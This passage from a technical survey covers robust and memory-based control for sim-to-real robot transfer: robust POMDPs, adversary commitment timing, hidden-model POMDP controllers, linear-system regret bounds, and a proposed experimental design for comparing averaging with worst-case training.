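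Data recorded from human operators are confounded if the operator reacts to something the robot's sensors miss, even when the correction uses the full history. Lanier and colleagues used human driving data, and Deng and Hanna had a person control the arm remotely. Random actions avoid this problem, but Lanier and colleagues found that in simulated tasks, data from random actions only sometimes led to successful adaptation, while expert data did so reliably.

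A correction can also go out of date. The muscle-driven arm changes slowly as its tendons stretch and its parts wear, so Schneider and colleagues have to collect new data and retrain at regular intervals. The short history they use captures the muscles' recent motion but not months of wear.

Finally, a simulator may omit too much to be worth correcting. Deng and colleagues tested three simplified simulators of a humanoid, again with a detailed simulation in place of reality. The crudest left out the arms and treated the upper body as one rigid piece. Policies trained in it without a correction let the robot fall within 63 steps, with or without randomization. ASTRA kept the robot up longer than the other transfer methods, but fine-tuning on 200 recorded runs also did well. The fine-tuned policy performed close to one trained on the recordings alone, so training in the crude simulator had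 added little. When the simulator included the position and velocity of every joint, fine-tuning helped much less and ASTRA's advantage grew.

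## Policies that both remember and hedge

Planning over beliefs requires knowing how likely a hidden variable is to change and how it affects the probabilities of different observations. An engineer who models wet feet may know that wetness persists and causes slips, but not whether the slip rate on wet feet is 20% or 60%. In a robust formulation, the engineer replaces the single transition kernel with an ambiguity set, which contains every kernel they consider possible, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over that set.

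### Beliefs under uncertain dynamics

Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, applied this idea to hidden state. For each full state and action, the designer specifies a set of possible probabilities for the next state and observation. The Bellman equation over beliefs then gains a minimum:

V(b) = max over a, min over p of [ r(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ],

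where p is the kernel that an imagined adversary picks from the ambiguity set to make the value as low as possible. The choice of p affects both the odds of each observation o and the next belief b′.

This makes the belief ambiguous too. Suppose the robot's feet are wet with probability 20% and dry feet slip on 5% of steps. One slip raises the probability of wet feet to 50% if wet feet slip on 20% of steps, but to 75% if they slip on 60%. Osogami resolves the ambiguity by updating the belief with the kernel the adversary would choose at that step. The resulting belief is right for planning against that adversary, but it may be a poor estimate of whether the feet are wet.

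Osogami proves that if the ambiguity set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the value is a convex function of the belief, as in an ordinary POMDP. Planning methods that work with a finite sample of beliefs can therefore be used here too. In a test problem, an agent had to find the better of two destinations and could first make a detour to an indicator meant to show which one it was. The indicator's nominal error rate was 10%, but the true rate could be higher, and the detour was worthwhile only if the indicator was reliable enough. Osogami's algorithm found a robust policy in 24 seconds.

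### When the adversary has to commit

The best guaranteed value depends on when the adversary makes its choices. In the two-action example, it may have to choose the setting once or may choose again at every attempt, and it may choose before or after seeing the controller's action. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best values a controller can guarantee are:

| | Adversary chooses before the action | Adversary sees the action first |
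|---|---|---|
| Setting chosen once | 3.84 | 2.94 |
| Setting chosen at every attempt | 0 | −4.74 |

If the adversary chooses its setting once, before the controller acts, the controller can try an action at random and then use the outcome. If the adversary sees the first action before choosing, it can make that attempt fail, but it then has to keep the same setting. If the adversary chooses again for each attempt, past outcomes don't help, and the controller can do no better than choose at random. If it also sees each action first, every attempt fails.

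In *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024) call the first distinction stickiness and the second the order of play. In their example of a delivery drone, a dented blade causes an unknown but fixed drift, while the effect of wind keeps changing. Stickiness can also be partial, as when a town tries out several positions for its drone detectors before settling on one.

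Timing matters in the two-action example because a single setting determines the outcomes of both actions. If the adversary could set each outcome separately, it would make both actions fail in all four cases. Theorists call an ambiguity set rectangular when the choices for different states and actions are independent. In a fully observed problem with a rectangular set, it makes no difference whether the adversary commits at the start. Bovy and colleagues show that it can matter when some of the state is hidden. In their rectangular counterexample, the best guaranteed value is 66⅔ if the adversary commits at the start and 65½ if it never does. The controller's actions depend on its memory, so the adversary gains by adapting its choices to earlier observations.

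A controller's value also depends on what the adversary can remember. In the two-action example, suppose a controller starts at random, repeats an action after a success and switches after a failure. An adversary that chooses the setting before each attempt but remembers the previous attempt can predict the controller's next action and make it fail, for a value of −3.84. An adversary with no memory or clock can do no better than choose each setting half the time, which gives the same controller an average of 0.

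Bovy and colleagues classify six earlier methods. Four of them, including Osogami's, let the adversary change its choice at every step after seeing the action. The paper on one of these four describes a single fixed but unknown model, but its method solves the version of the problem in which the model can change. Such a method would give an overcautious policy to a robot that carries the same unknown payload all day, because the method guards against a payload that changes in response to the robot's actions.

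### One controller for a set of models

A hidden-model POMDP makes the opposite assumption. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, define it as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transitions or rewards. The adversary picks one model at the start, and it stays fixed. The aim is to maximize the policy's value on its worst model:

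max over π, min over i of [ value of π in model i ].

The paper's introductory example is a grid with an obstacle in one of three positions. The agent can't observe its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller optimized for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the other two. A robust controller with only two memory values has at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three positions. It uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is.

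No algorithm can solve the general problem over an unlimited horizon, so Galesloot and colleagues search among finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory values. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Find the model on which the current controller does worst.
2. Improve the controller on that model with ten steps of gradient ascent, adjusting both how it acts and what it remembers.

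Improving the controller on one model may make it worse on another, so the algorithm keeps the best controller found so far. The first step, finding the worst model, would be slow if the algorithm checked every model separately. Galesloot and colleagues instead group models in which an action has the same effect, and a verification program then finds the worst model exactly.

The new algorithm was tested on six sets of models. Two competing approaches had an hour to plan for ten models sampled at random from each set. One planned for each model separately and kept the controller with the best worst-case performance. The other planned for the average, treating the ten models as equally likely. The table gives each controller's worst-case performance on the full set, scaled so that the new algorithm scores 1 after running on the full set for an hour. For each competing approach, it shows the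 better result from two planning methods.

| Benchmark | Models in full set | Planned for single models | Planned for the average of ten | Planned for the worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles (10,2) | 81 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles (8,5) | about 12,000 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
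| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

Planning for a single model was risky. Worst-case planning clearly beat averaging on Avoid and DPM, but the difference was small on the other four benchmarks. Some of the low scores may reflect slow computation, because a method that ran out of time received the score of a random policy. On Avoid, planning for ten models gave a better result than planning for all 1,600, which suggests that an hour was too short to optimize for the full set.

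In a cleaner comparison, Galesloot and colleagues changed only how the algorithm chooses a model in each round, replacing the worst model with a random one, as in domain randomization. The two versions performed about equally on Network, but on DPM random choice led to much lower and more erratic worst-case values, because a random draw from 131,000 models rarely picks a difficult one.

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to larger problems in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, then extract a finite-state controller that imitates it, because evaluating a recurrent network exactly is generally intractable. They compute exactly which model the controller performs worst on, add it to the worst cases from earlier rounds, and train the network on the whole set.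 The method outperformed existing solvers on problems with large state spaces.

### A guarantee for linear systems

Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, prove a bound on the sim-to-real gap for a policy that both remembers and hedges. Their systems are linear, with Gaussian noise:

next x = A·x + B·u + noise, y = C·x + noise.

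Here x is the hidden state, u is the command and y is the observation. The cost at each step is a known quadratic function of y and u. Each simulator has its own matrices A, B and C, and the policy may use the whole history.

Training minimizes the policy's largest gap across the simulators, where the gap is the policy's cost in a simulator minus the lowest possible cost there. This differs from minimizing the largest cost. Suppose the lowest possible cost is 100 with a heavy load and 10 with a light one. One policy has costs of 100 and 60, and another has costs of 105 and 15. Minimizing the largest cost selects the first policy, but minimizing the largest gap selects the second, because its largest gap is 5 and the first policy's is 50.

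If the real system is one of the simulators, the trained policy's gap there is no larger than its worst gap over the set. Since training minimizes the worst gap, any other policy's worst gap is at least as large. To bound the trained policy's gap, it is therefore enough to design one policy with a small gap in every simulator, even if nobody ever runs it. Chen and colleagues used a similar argument for domain randomization, but Hu and colleagues' bound doesn't include the factor M that averaging adds or depend on how often training draws a simulator close to reality.

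The policy they design for the proof starts with random commands to rule out unlikely systems. It then acts as if the real system were the one with the lowest achievable cost among those that still fit the data. Over H steps, its regret, and therefore the trained policy's gap, is at most on the order of

√(δ · H),

apart from logarithmic factors. The number δ measures the complexity of the set of simulators and grows at most polynomially with the numbers of state variables, commands and observations. The average loss per step therefore shrinks like 1/√H. A matching lower bound shows that no history-dependent policy can avoid a gap of order √H for every set of simulators.

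The proof depends on discarding old data. In these systems the belief comes from a Kalman filter, which combines each new reading with a prediction, and the influence of old readings fades exponentially. A window whose length grows only logarithmically with H is therefore enough. With the full history, δ would grow in proportion to H and the bound would be useless.

The assumptions exclude many robots. The real system must be stable without control, meaning that disturbances die out when every command is zero. A pole balanced on a cart fails this condition. The optimal controller for each simulator must also shrink deviations at every step, and errors in the belief must fade. A hidden variable that never changes, such as motor strength, can't be part of a stable x, so it has to enter as a difference between simulators. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimizer, and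 Hu and colleagues leave finding a more efficient training method to future work.

### Averaging over models or guarding against the worst

Limited training data can create hidden state, which is where the case for averaging starts. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that has seen only some of the situations it will face. Many MDPs fit its experience, and the agent doesn't know which one is real. The paper defines the epistemic POMDP, which works like a latent MDP. Each episode draws one of these MDPs according to its probability given the training data, and the agent isn't told which. If the designer's prior probabilities are correct, a policy's average return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected return in the real environment.

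Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of clothing. The agent keeps guessing a picture's label until it is right, losing 1 for each wrong guess. Each picture determines its label, so the task is an MDP, and a standard algorithm learns a policy that gives one fixed answer per picture. On a new picture, that policy may repeat a wrong answer forever. Suppose one label for the new picture has probability 80% and another has 20%. A policy that tries the likelier label first and then the other makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. The best memoryless policy chooses the labels with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 80% and 20%, or two to one, and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

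The practical algorithm in the same paper has no memory. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes disagreement among them. In tests on new levels of four video games, it clearly beat a standard algorithm on three and matched it on the fourth. These results support taking uncertainty into account, but don't show whether remembering the current episode helps.

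Averaging over candidate models requires a prior, and *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) warns that an arbitrary prior can conceal poor behavior in one of the models. In the two-action example, suppose the designer believes that 90% of machines are in setting 1. The policy with the best average tries a₁ first and then chooses based on the outcome. It earns 4.74 in setting 1 and 2.94 in setting 2, for an expected average of 4.56. The worst-case policy hedges by making its first choice at random and earns 3.84 in both settings. That is 0.72 less on average than the first policy if the designer is right, but 0.90 more in setting 2.

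Remembering and hedging are closely related. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) shows that guarding against the worst of a finite set of models is equivalent to solving a single POMDP in which the hidden state includes the model's label and an adversary chooses the initial belief. In the two-action example, the adversary's best choice is to assign probability one half to each model. The highest average value under that belief is 3.84, the same as the worst-case optimum.

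### When the true variable is outside the set

None of these guarantees covers a hidden variable that every candidate model omits. Ghosh and colleagues' equality requires the real MDP to come from the prior, and Hu and colleagues' bound requires the real system to be one of the simulators. The worst-case value of a finite-state controller is a lower bound only for models in the set. Galesloot and colleagues tested their controllers on models not used in planning, but those models came from the same family and differed in ways the designers had specified.

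Averaging with equal weights and worst-case planning can both fail if the set contains only the two fixed settings. Both can produce the controller that repeats after a success and switches after a failure. That controller does worse than a coin toss on a machine whose setting flips after every attempt.

The designer does better to include uncertainty about how long the setting lasts than to let the adversary choose the setting freely at every attempt. With a free choice, the best guarantee would be 0, and the controller would gain nothing from memory on machines whose setting is fixed. If the chance of a flip between attempts can instead be anywhere from 0 to 30%, the same controller guarantees a value of 1.53 and still earns 3.84 if the setting never changes.

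A guarantee can still hold when the real environment is outside the set, if the errors are small. If the real probabilities after every history differ by at most ε from those of one model in the set, the simulation lemma applies with whole histories in place of states, and limits how far a policy's real value can fall below its value in that model. But a missing variable that persists can make ε large, and ε is 1 for the machine that flips after every attempt.

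### Testing memory and robustness together

A direct test would compare policies with and without memory, each trained for average and for worst-case performance. None of these papers does this. Galesloot and colleagues compared only controllers with memory, Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm has no memory, and Hu and colleagues' result is theoretical. Siekmann and colleagues varied both memory and randomization in their experiments with Cassie, but they trained only for average performance.

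An adequate test would need six groups of policies. Memoryless and recurrent policies would each be trained on a single simulator, for average performance across a set of simulators, and for worst-case performance across the same set. The networks should be similar in size, and each group should get the same amount of computation, including the time spent searching for worst cases. The hidden variable should be one for which memory is useful.

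Researchers should then test the policy on the real system under three conditions: a hidden value that is common in training, one at the edge of the set, and one that changes over time in a way no training model allows. They should report the score for each condition separately, because a policy may do well under one and badly under another. They should also use one batch of trials to identify the worst condition and a separate batch to measure its score, since the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be too low.

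The test would also have to be larger than most robot experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 70% to 85% at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 120 trials. Detecting whether worst-case training helps recurrent policies 15 points more than memoryless ones takes roughly twice as many trials per group. Peng and colleagues ran at most 28 trials per policy on the Fetch arm. Repeated trials of one trained network also don't measure how much results vary between training runs, so each group would need several networks trained from different random seeds.
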